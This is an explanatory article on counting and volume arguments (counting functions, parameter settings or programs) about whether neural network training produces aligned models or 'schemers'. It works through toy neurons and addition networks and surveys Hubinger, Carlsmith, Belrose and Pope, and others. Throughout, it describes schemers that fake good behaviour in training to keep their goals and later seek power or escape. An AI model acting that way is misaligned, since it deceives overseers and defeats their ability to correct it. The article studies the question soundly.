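# Counting functions or counting parameter settings: volume arguments about which goals training finds

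## Two ways to count the models that fit the training data

Volume arguments are a way of predicting how a machine-learning system will behave after training, or which goals it will have. Many different models can reproduce the same training examples but behave differently on inputs the examples don't cover. A volume argument estimates how much of the space of candidate models each kind occupies, and treats the kind that occupies more as more probable. It is a form of counting argument, which infers that training will probably produce a property because more of the candidates have it. The reasoning matters for AI safety because a model could pass every test in training and still be dangerous afterwards. Writers on the subject disagree sharply about how useful such counts are, and part of the disagreement is about what to count.

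### Parameters, functions and training

Most current AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes these as layers of connected processing units, or neurons, in which each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight. A neuron multiplies its inputs by the weights, sums the results and usually adds a constant called its bias. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, and parameter space is the set of all their possible settings.

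A setting of a network's parameters determines its output for every possible input. This mapping from inputs to outputs is the function the network computes. Very different settings can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. Function space is the set of all input-output mappings, with each mapping counted once however many settings produce it.

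In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave the name "parameter-function map" to the rule that assigns to each parameter setting θ the function f_θ that the network computes. They care about the map because training searches parameter space, but the model's performance on new data depends on the function.

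The usual training method is gradient descent. Developers draw the network's starting parameters at random from the initialization distribution. They run the network on training examples and measure its error. For each parameter, they calculate whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and they nudge all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. They repeat this update many times. In the common form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a random batch of examples instead of the whole set.

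### Why the examples leave new inputs open

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return a whole number from 0 to 18. A learner has seen three examples: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Most people would guess that the output always equals the input. But each of the other 16 inputs could go to any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, agree with the examples. Exactly one nineteenth of these functions send 0 to 0, one nineteenth send 0 to 1, and so on for every possible output. One rival to the obvious guess is the remainder when x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is divided by 19, which fits all three examples and sends 0 to 9.

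In general, if there are n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m examples, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the examples. These functions divide evenly among the k outputs on any unseen input, so a learner that gave each of them equal probability would do no better than chance on that input, however many examples it had seen.

Real networks do much better than chance on new data, so something must make training prefer some fitting functions to others. Whatever does this is called inductive bias, and it can come from the network's architecture, the initialization distribution or the training method. For Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the basic puzzle of deep learning is why, of all the functions with no training error, networks find the tiny fraction that also work on new data.

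Language models, too, can fit their training examples without behaving well elsewhere. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a language model saved at different points in its initial, general training, gave them all the same further training on insecure computer code, and then tested them for misaligned choices on broader questions. Some copies became measurably more misaligned than before, and others became slightly safer. Because the additional examples were identical, the different results must have come from differences between the copies before that further training.

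AI safety researchers worry about a model's goals as well as its answers. An aligned model pursues the intended goal, the one its developers want it to have, on new inputs as well as on the training examples. A schemer behaves well in training only because this serves a different goal, which it will pursue later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word more narrowly, for a model that understands its training process and performs well in it in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Not every misaligned model is a schemer. A model may have picked up a wrong goal that happens to fit the examples, without any plan behind its good behaviour. Schemers are especially awkward because tests of behaviour may not distinguish them from aligned models, and the arguments for expecting them rely on the number of goals that would motivate scheming.

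### A unit with 27 settings

A single artificial neuron is small enough for a reader to check every setting by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b

is above 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. Let w1, w2 and b each be −1, 0 or 1. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings.

When b is −1, the sum exceeds 0 only if both weights and both inputs are 1. So one of the nine settings with b = −1 computes AND (output 1 only when both inputs are 1), and the other eight output 0 on every input. When b is 0, the four settings with no positive weight also output 0 on every input, so twelve settings compute "always 0". Four settings compute "always 1", all with b = 1. Each of the remaining eleven settings computes a function that no other setting computes, so there are 13 distinct functions in total.

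Two yes-or-no inputs allow 16 functions, so three are missing. No neuron of this type can compute XOR ("exactly one input is 1") or its opposite, whatever its parameters. The third, "not both", would need b = 2.

Suppose the unit now has two training examples, in which the inputs (0,0) and (1,0) should both produce 0. The example at (0,0) rules out every setting with b = 1. All nine settings with b = −1 fit both examples, and so do the six with b = 0 in which w1 is not positive. These 15 settings compute four functions.

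| Function that fits | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,1) | Settings (w1, w2, b) | Chance, counting functions | Chance, counting settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 settings | 1/4 | 12/15 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, −1) | 1/4 | 1/15 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 1/4 | 1/15 |
| x2 and not x1 | 1 | 0 | (−1, 1, 0) | 1/4 | 1/15 |

Both columns of chances come from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. They differ only in what counts as a possibility. The general rule kⁿ⁻ᵐ gives 2⁴⁻² = 4 functions, and spreading probability evenly over them makes 0 and 1 equally likely at each unseen input. Spreading it evenly over the settings gives the unit a 13/15 chance of outputting 0 at (0,1) and the same chance at (1,1).

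Suppose x1 is 1 when somebody has requested a payment, x2 is 1 when a supervisor has approved it, and an output of 1 releases the money. The two examples teach the unit to hold the money when there is no approval, but neither covers a case in which a supervisor did approve.

If the account is frozen and the developers want no payment ever to leave it, "always 0" is the intended behaviour. For the same unit and the same data, counting functions gives a 1/4 chance of getting it, while counting settings gives a far more reassuring 12/15, or 80%.

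If the developers want the unit to pay when there is both a request and an approval, the intended function is AND. Its chance is 1/4 when we count functions and 1/15 when we count settings. Whether counting settings raises or lowers the predicted chance of the behaviour the developers want depends on whether many settings produce it.

The type of failure also matters, because a unit that releases money on an approval that nobody requested is worse than a unit that never pays. Two of the four fitting functions, "x2" and "x2 and not x1", release money this way, so counting functions gives this failure a probability of 1/2. Counting settings gives it 2/15. Counting settings therefore implies that developers who want AND will probably fail to get it, but that the failure will probably be harmless.

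More data does not always bring the two counts closer together. If we add the example that (0,1) should produce 0, only "always 0" and AND remain. Counting functions then gives AND a probability of 1/2, while counting settings gives it 1/13, barely higher than before. If we instead add the example that (1,1) should produce 1, we eliminate "always 0" and its twelve settings. AND and "x2" remain with one setting each, so both methods give each function a probability of 1/2.

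### What counts as an equal share of parameter space

Counting parameter settings depends partly on a choice of measure, meaning how much weight each region of parameter space gets. This choice is necessary because parameters in real networks can take almost any value, so the settings can't be counted one by one. The volume of a function is the share of parameter space, under a stated measure, whose settings compute that function exactly or nearly.

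Suppose w1, w2 and b can each take any value between −1 and 1, all equally likely, and the two training examples stay the same. Integration gives "always 0" a share of 13/18 of the fitting region, about 72%. "x2" and "x2 and not x1" get 1/9 each, and AND gets 1/18. The ranking is almost the same as before, but the shares are different. If b ranges from −4 to 4 and the weights keep their original range, "always 0" rises to 14/15 and the other three functions get 1/45 each, because a strongly negative b makes the output 0 whatever the weights are.

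Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, found the same effect in units of this type with seven inputs. As they widened the distribution of b, a growing share of the settings computed "always 0" or "always 1", and in the limit each of these functions accounted for half of the settings. But they proved that without b, if the distribution of the weights is symmetric about zero, the number of input combinations on which the unit outputs 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 127.

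The map from settings to functions matters as much as the measure. Suppose the unit with 27 settings outputs 1 when the sum is at least 0, instead of above 0. Only six settings then fit the two original examples. Four of them compute "always 0", and none computes AND. A developer who wanted AND would have a 1/15 chance of getting it with the original unit and no chance with the changed one, although the two differ only when the sum is exactly 0.

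For networks of any practical size, researchers estimate volumes by drawing parameters at random many times and recording how often each function turns up. Mingard, Rees and colleagues write P(f) for the probability that a random draw from the initialization distribution computes the function f, which is the volume of f under that measure. The blog post *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* gives an example in which a small network labels each of 100 images of handwritten digits as even or odd. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, so if all were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. In ten million random draws of the network's parameters, some labellings had a probability as high as 0.05, so the volumes are uneven, as they are in the table for the 27-setting unit.

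Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, stayed closer to literal counting. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1, so a network has a finite number of settings. Even their smallest network, with 75,958 weights, has 2 to the power 75,958 settings, so they had to use a sampling technique from statistical physics to estimate how many of the settings that fit the training data also do well on new data.

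The function with the most settings need not be simple or good. Someone could build a device with 27 settings, twelve of which compute XOR. The post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives a less contrived example, a learner whose functions are polynomials and which, according to the post, favours a complicated curve over the simplest one that fits. A commenter doubted that this learner behaves that way but agreed that one could build a learner that does. Whether the intended behaviour is the one with many settings has to be checked for each kind of network and each task.

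Nobody has a table like the one above for aligned models and schemers. A frontier model has too many parameters for anyone to list their possible settings, and no one knows how to tell from a setting which goal, if any, the model has. People who argue about scheming have mostly counted goals instead.

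## The counting arguments for scheming and what each one counts

Much of the debate goes back to *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Deceptive alignment is his term for scheming. A schemer and an aligned model behave identically in training, so Hubinger treats which one developers will get as a question about inductive bias. He compares it to training a network on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another, then swapping the colours. A rule about colour and a rule about shape fit the training data equally well, so the network's bias determines which one it learns. He says that networks learn the colour rule.

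### Christ, Luther and Pascal

Hubinger thinks researchers understand these biases poorly, so he works through two possibilities. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, and the order in which a model learns its abilities matters. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early in training.

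Hubinger gave evidence for both high and low path dependence. When researchers gave copies of the language model BERT further training on the same data, the copies sometimes did equally well on later tests and sometimes differed widely, which points to high path dependence. The evidence for low path dependence comes from "grokking", in which a network learning arithmetic goes a long time without finding a general rule and then converges on exactly the right algorithm. But a member of the audience pointed out that this effect disappears without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

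His counting argument applies to the low path dependence case. If the route training takes affects where it ends, we can't learn much from the number of possible end points until we know which ones training can easily reach. For high path dependence, he argues instead that the model picks up rough goals early in training, and that turning these into long-term goals is a small change that immediately gives the model a reason to do well in training. He expects deceptive models in both cases.

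The count also depends on an assumption about how thorough the training is. In one experiment, the coin in a video game always sat at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of toward the coin. Developers can fix this by moving the coin. Hubinger supposes that they keep making such fixes until only a model that fully understands what they want can perform perfectly. He then sorts the remaining models into three classes, using an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible and three people follow it perfectly for different reasons.

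| Nickname | Hubinger's term | Why the model behaves well in training | Number of such models, according to Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ | Internally aligned | It has exactly the goal the developers intended | Essentially one |
| Luther | Corrigibly aligned | Its goal is to find out what the developers want and do that | More than one |
| Pascal | Deceptively aligned | It wants something else and expects punishment if it disobeys | A huge number |

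There is only one Christ because there is only one way to have exactly the same goal as the developers. There are several Luthers because a model can look up the developers' wishes in several equivalent places, just as a believer could read any of several identical Bibles. A Pascal can have any long-term goal. Since Pascals are the most numerous, Hubinger infers that specifying one probably takes the fewest bits, so a bias towards simplicity would favour them.

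Charlie Steiner, commenting on the transcript, questioned Hubinger's count of one. He wants an AI that can handle situations he would struggle to understand, not one that makes the same decisions he would. Hubinger conceded that he might have put the point too strongly. He said a Christ could understand the world much better than its developers, but there was still approximately one because its goal has to match theirs exactly. Steiner replied that there are several ways to extrapolate a person's wishes, though far fewer than there are ways to be deceptive. The size of the aligned class therefore depends on how close a match counts as aligned, as well as on what is being counted.

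Hubinger also gives what he calls a more concrete version of the argument. He divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. All three classes need the first two parts to perform well, so they differ mainly in how much code it takes to write down the goal, and a Pascal's goal can be very short. He compares only the simplest member of each class, by its length in bits, and uses that length as a stand-in for the count.

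Someone in the audience objected that a schemer must be more complex, since it needs its own goal and a model of the training process. Hubinger answered that a schemer can work out what the developers want each time it runs, so its parameters don't have to specify that. He said the extra computation would make it slower than an aligned model, but its weights would be no more complex. A bias towards fast models would therefore count against schemers, but he doubts this will help much, because he thinks such a bias makes models worse at handling new data.

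### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at 25%, assuming that developers use baseline machine-learning methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. In the comments on his talk, Hubinger estimated about an 80% chance that deceptively aligned models would appear if reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments is the first route to transformative AI. He asked readers not to take the figure too seriously.

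Carlsmith sets out the count more explicitly than Hubinger does. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, a stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. What he calls the strict counting argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To get high reward, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal. It might want gold coins in this episode, or the reward itself, or something that nearly always goes together with the coins.
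2. A schemer can get high reward with almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode.
3. So, among the models that get high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 2 holds only if scheming is a good strategy, for example because behaving well in training stops developers from changing the model's goal. Carlsmith grants this for the sake of the argument. Step 1 groups aligned models with misaligned non-schemers, such as models that want reward for its own sake. If the argument fails, the probability it assigned to schemers may therefore go to other misaligned models rather than to aligned ones.

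Carlsmith has doubts about step 4. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but people can still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. (He heard the example from Ben Garfinkel.) To conclude that SGD will probably produce a schemer because there are more schemers, we would have to assume that it is equally likely to produce each individual model that gets high reward. He isn't sure that this is a good approximation, because schemers differ from other models in ways that might matter to training.

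Someone might argue that because we don't know which models training favours, we should treat each one as equally likely to be the favourite. Carlsmith replies with an analogy in which we guess where Bob went for dinner without knowing whether he prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food. If his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, odds of ten to one on Chinese over Mexican may still be far too high, because Bob might prefer Mexican food. Since we don't know his taste, we might give each cuisine, rather than each restaurant, a similar probability. If the cuisines were equally likely, each Mexican restaurant would be ten times as likely as each Chinese one.

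Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants can still matter, because more Chinese restaurants means more variation in quality, which makes an exceptionally good one more likely. In the same way, a large class of schemers might include some that training strongly favours. But a small class could also contain exactly the models that training favours.

Carlsmith also asks how large a numerical advantage would have to be to decide the outcome. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could at least halve the set of goals still in play. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the advantage, and a friend of Carlsmith's informally estimated that a very large training run may involve more than a million. Training could therefore overcome even a huge ratio, but extra steps won't separate schemers from non-schemers if both get the same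 reward and do equally well on everything else that affects training. Carlsmith thinks training may favour non-schemers, because schemers use computation on their scheming.

He is persuaded by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training won't produce a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals is a reason to take scheming seriously, but it doesn't determine how likely scheming is. By contrast, he wouldn't by default give significant weight to the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it wants the staff who built it to get raises, since that depends on one peculiar goal.

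Carlsmith admits that the hazy argument is "unprincipled and informal". He worries that he may find it persuasive mainly because the people around him take scheming seriously. The argument also leaves open how much weight counts as "substantial".

Both versions leave the unit of counting unclear. In the strict argument, step 2 is about goals and step 3 is about models, and the move between them is safe only if each goal comes with roughly the same number of models. The equivalent condition for functions fails badly in the 27-setting unit, where one of the four functions that fit the data had twelve settings and the others had one each. Carlsmith says in a footnote that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems to be infinite, so it needs a measure, and that he uses "count" as a loose approximation. He adds that a network on a real computer has a finite number of possible parameter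 settings, which would allow a literal count, but he doesn't estimate how many of them would produce schemers.

Mark Xu, whom Carlsmith quotes, counts the objectives that a single model pursues. A capable model pursues many things, and most of them are means to its final goal. Xu infers that most models pursuing any given objective, such as good performance in training, pursue it as a means to something else. This inference requires another assumption about weights, because a few objectives could be the final goals of a great many models.

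### "Many ways to perform well in training"

The same thought reached a wider public in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A page on the book's website says that an AI might pursue goals other than its training target because "there are many ways to perform well in training". For example, an AI trained to paint a barn red may end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, or more likely with a mixture of many preferences. Each of these would lead it to paint this barn red, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AI was much smarter.

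This argument counts motivations, or collections of them, and it supports a weaker conclusion than Carlsmith's because an AI that likes bright colours has a goal its developers didn't intend but isn't pretending to be aligned. The page gives no probability for any particular outcome. The argument's main support is an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproducing but left most of them uninterested in donating to sperm and egg banks. That analogy is evidence about how one selection process turned out, and it would be just as strong if nobody counted motivations.

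Yudkowsky and Soares do use a majority claim elsewhere. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes them as saying that most possible goals related to role-playing, including friendly role-playing, lead to bad results when an AI pursues them hard. Barnett and colleagues answer with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many goals could explain the cookies, and perhaps most possible goals related to sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody concludes that the coworker is probably a poisoner. The example shows that a kind of goal can make up most of the possible goals without being probable. It is convincing partly because we already know a lot about coworkers. People disagree about what should replace that knowledge for a new kind of AI. Barnett and colleagues point to the everyday behaviour of current chatbots, which Yudkowsky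 and Soares consider weak evidence about motives.

The *AI Goals Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that published a detailed scenario of AI development, gives a similar counting argument and an objection to it. One of its categories of goals an AI might develop is "other", which covers goals that are neither the intended ones nor obvious substitutes for them. The forecast notes in favour of this category that it contains the vast majority of possible goals, but also that for most specific goals of this kind it is hard to tell a plausible story of how an AI would come to have them. Dividing a category more finely increases the number of goals in it without making the category more likely.

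### Was Hubinger counting functions?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) attacked these arguments by pointing out that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks merely memorize their training examples, which is not what happens. Whether this refutes Hubinger depends on what he was counting, and he replied in the comments that they had misunderstood his argument. Belrose had read it as a count over function space, and thought Carlsmith had too. Hubinger said he usually thinks of it as a count over infinite strings of bits.

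He means strings that a computer reads as programs. A shorter program leaves more of the string free to contain anything. In a ten-bit memory, 128 strings begin with a given three-bit program, but only two begin with a given nine-bit program. Counting strings therefore favours short programs. It also adds up all the ways of writing the same function.

To explain the difference, Hubinger gave readers of the post a puzzle about data points on a straight line. Someone argues that a learner will memorize the points, because there is only one way to implement the line but many ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else. Hubinger thinks the mistake is "only one way", because many programs produce the same line, and even the simplest of them can have any amount of useless code added.

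This makes Hubinger's own "only one" Christ puzzling, because a network can have exactly the intended goal under many different parameter settings. When a commenter raised this objection, Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level in a talk, and that the counting arguments he likes have always been about parameterizations, meaning the different settings or programs that implement a function. He agreed that a count made directly in function space won't work.

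The transcript supports both readings. When an audience member asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or literal parameters, Hubinger said that several implementations can compute the same function but that the correspondence is "pretty close". He then said that he usually meant either weight space or the space of functions over all inputs. He describes simplicity more clearly, as how much code it takes to specify the algorithm in the weights, and Carlsmith reads him the same way.

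The numbers in the talk don't all count the same kind of thing either. One Christ makes sense as a count of functions or goals. But if the several Luthers differ only in which of several equivalent Bibles they consult, they all behave the same way, so they are different algorithms for the same function. If Hubinger counted Christs by the same rule, he would have to include every way of implementing the intended goal, and there would be many Christs too.

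The argument could survive this correction, but it would need different support. If schemers' goals take less code to write down, more strings will encode schemers, but because the code is shorter, not because the goals are more varied. For real networks, someone would have to show that more parameter settings produce schemers than produce aligned models. Hubinger accepts that counting a network's actual parameter settings would be the right kind of argument, but thinks researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to do this. He instead reasons about simplified models of training, such as a preference for short programs or small circuits. Belrose objects that the resulting conclusions come from learning procedures that work very differently from gradient descent.

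As one commenter noted, Carlsmith had already declined to endorse the strict argument. Belrose and Pope replied that the hazy version has the same fault, because it also spreads probability roughly evenly, but over undefined "ways" of becoming a schemer. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said it would be "super good news" if the arguments for scheming all turned out to be bogus.

Belrose still considered functions the natural thing to count, and thought that counts over parameters, programs or circuits made weaker arguments for scheming. Function counts are also the easiest to test, because for small tasks we can calculate how many functions fit the training data and compare the prediction with what networks learn.

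## What counting functions predicts about neural networks

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope apply the logic of Carlsmith's strict argument to a question that machine learning has already answered. They replace schemers with networks that overfit, meaning networks that memorize their training examples and do badly on new data:

1. To do well on new data, a network has to compute a fairly specific function.
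2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new data.
3. So, among the networks that fit the training examples, there are more that overfit than that do well on new data.
4. Other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a network that overfits.

The conclusion is false, because trained networks usually generalize, meaning they also do well on new data of the same kind. Belrose and Pope infer that "there are more of them" is a bad reason to expect training to produce something, whether overfitting networks or schemers. They consider their parody's premises stronger than the original's, which seems right, since we can count the functions that fit a small data set but don't know how to count goals.

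Before deep learning, many researchers believed the parody's conclusion, assuming that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. Belrose and Pope cite a 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which illustrates the worry with polynomials. Infinitely many polynomial curves pass exactly through a given set of points, and almost all of them make terrible predictions elsewhere.

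### Adding four-digit numbers

Belrose and Pope apply the parody to a network that learns to add two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million input pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power 100,000,000 functions from input pairs to sums, only one of which is addition.

The network trains on 992 examples. By the rule kⁿ⁻ᵐ, 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit them, or about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

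If 4,812 + 3,377 is not among the training examples, a function drawn uniformly at random from those that fit them has a 1 in 19,999 chance of giving the correct answer, 8,189. Such a function would get about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million unseen problems right. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the proportion of these functions that get more than half of the unseen problems right, but their software rounded it to zero. A calculation using logarithms gives roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000.

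In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on between 144 and 1,008 addition problems. They measured its test loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answers on unseen problems. As they added training examples, the loss fell along one curve until about 415 examples and then along a steeper one. Their plots don't show the share of sums the network got right, so we can't tell from them how close it came to perfect addition. But if training were equally likely to find any function that fits the training examples, adding examples would not help with unseen problems at all.

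Writing out one of these functions as a table would take about 179 megabytes. The dimensions that Caballero and colleagues give for their network imply roughly 200,000 parameters, which take up less than one megabyte, so the network can compute only a minute fraction of the functions in the count. We should count only the functions that the network can represent, but nobody has done that. Belrose and Pope reject one possible defense of the parody's reasoning, that networks can only represent functions that generalize, because researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their examples and fail on everything else.

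Counting functions also wrongly predicts that wider networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions and most of those are bad. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, provided that developers adjust the initialization and the size of the training steps to the width. A commenter gave an explanation that fits the opposing view. A wider network can implement more algorithms, including simpler ones that take more computation, so a bias towards simplicity can lead training to a simpler algorithm.

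### From memorizing to scheming

Belrose and Pope parody Carlsmith's hazy argument too, by pointing out that there also seem to be "lots of ways" for a network to overfit and still do well in training. They put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less", compared with Carlsmith's 25%.

The parody can't support a probability as low as 0.1% by itself. If an argument for scheming provides no evidence, dropping it leaves us with whatever probability the other considerations support. Belrose and Pope mention two such considerations. First, they describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. (This has less force for models that reason in many written steps.) Second, they say networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas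 a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. These are claims about what training favours, and the 0.1% depends on them much more than on the addition example.

They also write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize the way humans want, because otherwise it would have no economic value. One commenter objected that the bias has nothing to do with what humans want. Developers have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalize, and when it generalizes badly they collect more varied data and try again. If the commenter is right, the commercial success of deep learning comes partly from people noticing and fixing failures, which they can't do for failures they miss.

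Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, published a version of the objection in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), based on an earlier draft of Belrose and Pope's post. He quotes the draft's diagnosis that both arguments "are counting the wrong things", whereas the published post blames the principle of indifference itself. The draft's diagnosis leaves open the possibility of repairing the arguments by counting the right things. Turner thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate what volume of parameter space leads to scheming, taking into account that many parameter settings compute the same function. He considers this much harder than counting functions and sees no guarantee that the argument can be repaired.

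Turner, who wrote two papers of counting arguments that he calls irrelevant, concludes that such arguments provide roughly zero evidence. He limits this conclusion to models that get general training on text followed by light reinforcement learning from human ratings, and he excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about very long training on rewards for achieving outcomes, Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea", though he didn't think it obviously led to disaster. Carlsmith's 25% is about goal-directed AIs, so the two estimates are partly about different systems.

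In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument for AI doom to a creationist one. Creationists calculate that very few sequences of amino acids make a working protein, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. They leave out selection and the similarity between working proteins. The proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution could make one by modifying the other. Gyges thinks AI development works the same way, because developers start from human data and existing models instead of drawing minds at random. This is a good reason not to treat all possible minds as equally likely, but it leaves open whether the minds near existing models include schemers.

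### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger also rejects counts over function space, but in his puzzle about points on a line, he attributes the parody's mistake to a single premise, that there is only one way to implement the line. He accepts that whatever has the greater total weight is the likelier result of training, as long as the total covers every way of implementing each function. Belrose and Pope would reject that inference.

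We can make the same correction for addition. Suppose a computer has 100,000 bits of memory, reads a program from the beginning and ignores whatever comes after it, and suppose a program for adding takes 1,000 bits. A program that memorizes has to list the 992 examples. Each example takes about 41 bits (27 for the pair of inputs and 14 for the sum), so the list takes about 40,000 bits.

| Program | Approximate length | Number of memories that begin with it | Result on unseen problems |
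|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two numbers | 1,000 bits | 2 to the power 99,000 | All right |
| Lists the 992 examples and answers 0 to everything else | 40,000 bits | 2 to the power 60,000 | Nearly all wrong |

Now suppose that the computer uses the 60,000 bits after the list, instead of ignoring them, to make up answers to the other problems, and that every setting of those bits produces a different function. Then there are 2 to the power 60,000 memorizing functions and only one that adds, so counting functions overwhelmingly favours memorizing. But the memories that add still outnumber those that memorize by 2 to the power 39,000 to one.

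The table also provides an answer to a second parody by Belrose and Pope, about simplicity. They point out that an overfitting network could do something very simple outside its training examples, such as always giving the same answer. By the reasoning used to argue that schemers are simpler than aligned models, overfitting would then be simpler than generalizing. But the network would still have to store the examples, and here that list is 40 times as long as the program that adds. Carlsmith similarly replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function doesn't seem simple.

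With few enough examples, though, the second parody would be right. Twenty examples take only about 800 bits, so a count of memories would favour the list. The count predicts memorizing when data is scarce and adding when it is plentiful. The figure of 1,000 bits is invented, so we can't use it to predict where the switch should come in a real network, and a network's parameters aren't a program followed by unused bits. But the example shows that a count can predict generalization, so the failure of the count over functions doesn't mean that every count fails.

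### What the failure to memorize says about schemers

Carlsmith defends the hazy argument by asking what we should have believed before anyone knew how networks behave. He returns to the example of Bob, whose choice of restaurant we had to guess. Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Last week Bob went out for fun. Going by the counts, we would have guessed the cinema, but he played golf because he likes it. Carlsmith doesn't think this should make us much less confident that Bob ate Chinese food on Saturday.

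In the same way, he thinks it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a "hefty" probability before seeing the evidence. Someone who knew all the philosophical objections to indifference, but nothing about machine learning, shouldn't have been very surprised if SGD had overfitted. The 2006 textbook is consistent with this account. But the comparison to a single golf outing understates the evidence. Networks have generalized on many tasks, and someone who had seen counts give the wrong answer about Bob every weekend for years would trust the next count less.

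*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position between the two. Its writer argues in the comments that counts provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they reflect how developers train AI systems. The writer supposes that of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs, because most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution has repeatedly produced clever animals with legs. We don't know how hard it would be to set up a training process that produces harmless AIs as reliably.

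Carlsmith accepts that generalization would be evidence against scheming if it showed that training prefers some type of model that excludes schemers. This would be like learning that Bob, in another city full of Chinese restaurants, had gone out of his way to find a Mexican one. But it is hard to say what that type is. "Models that behave similarly in training and on test data" doesn't exclude schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Carlsmith thinks simplicity is a more promising candidate, but it would exclude schemers only if they aren't simple, and some people expect them to be.

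Ordinary tests can reveal little in the addition example. A network might add correctly except when the first number is 7,777, in which case it answers 0. If the 992 training examples are random, there is about a 90% chance that none starts with 7,777, and then the network fits them all. It gets 99.99% of all possible problems right, and a test on 1,000 random problems would miss the exception about nine times out of ten.

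This network generalizes by the usual standard. Overfitting networks fail ordinary tests, but a competent schemer would pass them. The success of neural networks on such tests is therefore strong evidence against an even draw over functions and very weak evidence against schemers. There is also reason to doubt that training would produce the network with the exception, because its program is longer than one that simply adds. If Hubinger is right that schemers need no more code than aligned models, this reason doesn't apply to schemers, and the parody doesn't test whether he is right.

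### Is a weighted count still a count?

In a later review of Belrose and Pope's post, the writer Zack Davis questioned why anyone should talk about counting if simplicity explains which goals training finds. Davis thought the post's core point was important, because arguments from the number of goals seemed to imply that networks shouldn't generalize, and asked what the correct argument would look like. Davis reasoned that if simpler goals are more likely, we should expect the simplest goal that fits, not a random draw from a large space.

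Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A list of goals such as "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list that contains only "helpfulness", and the string "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program contains only the shorter string, the computer reads whatever random bits come next in memory and treats them as the goal. The longer string has 12 extra characters, or 96 bits in the usual encoding, so about 2⁹⁶ times as many possible memory contents begin with the shorter one.

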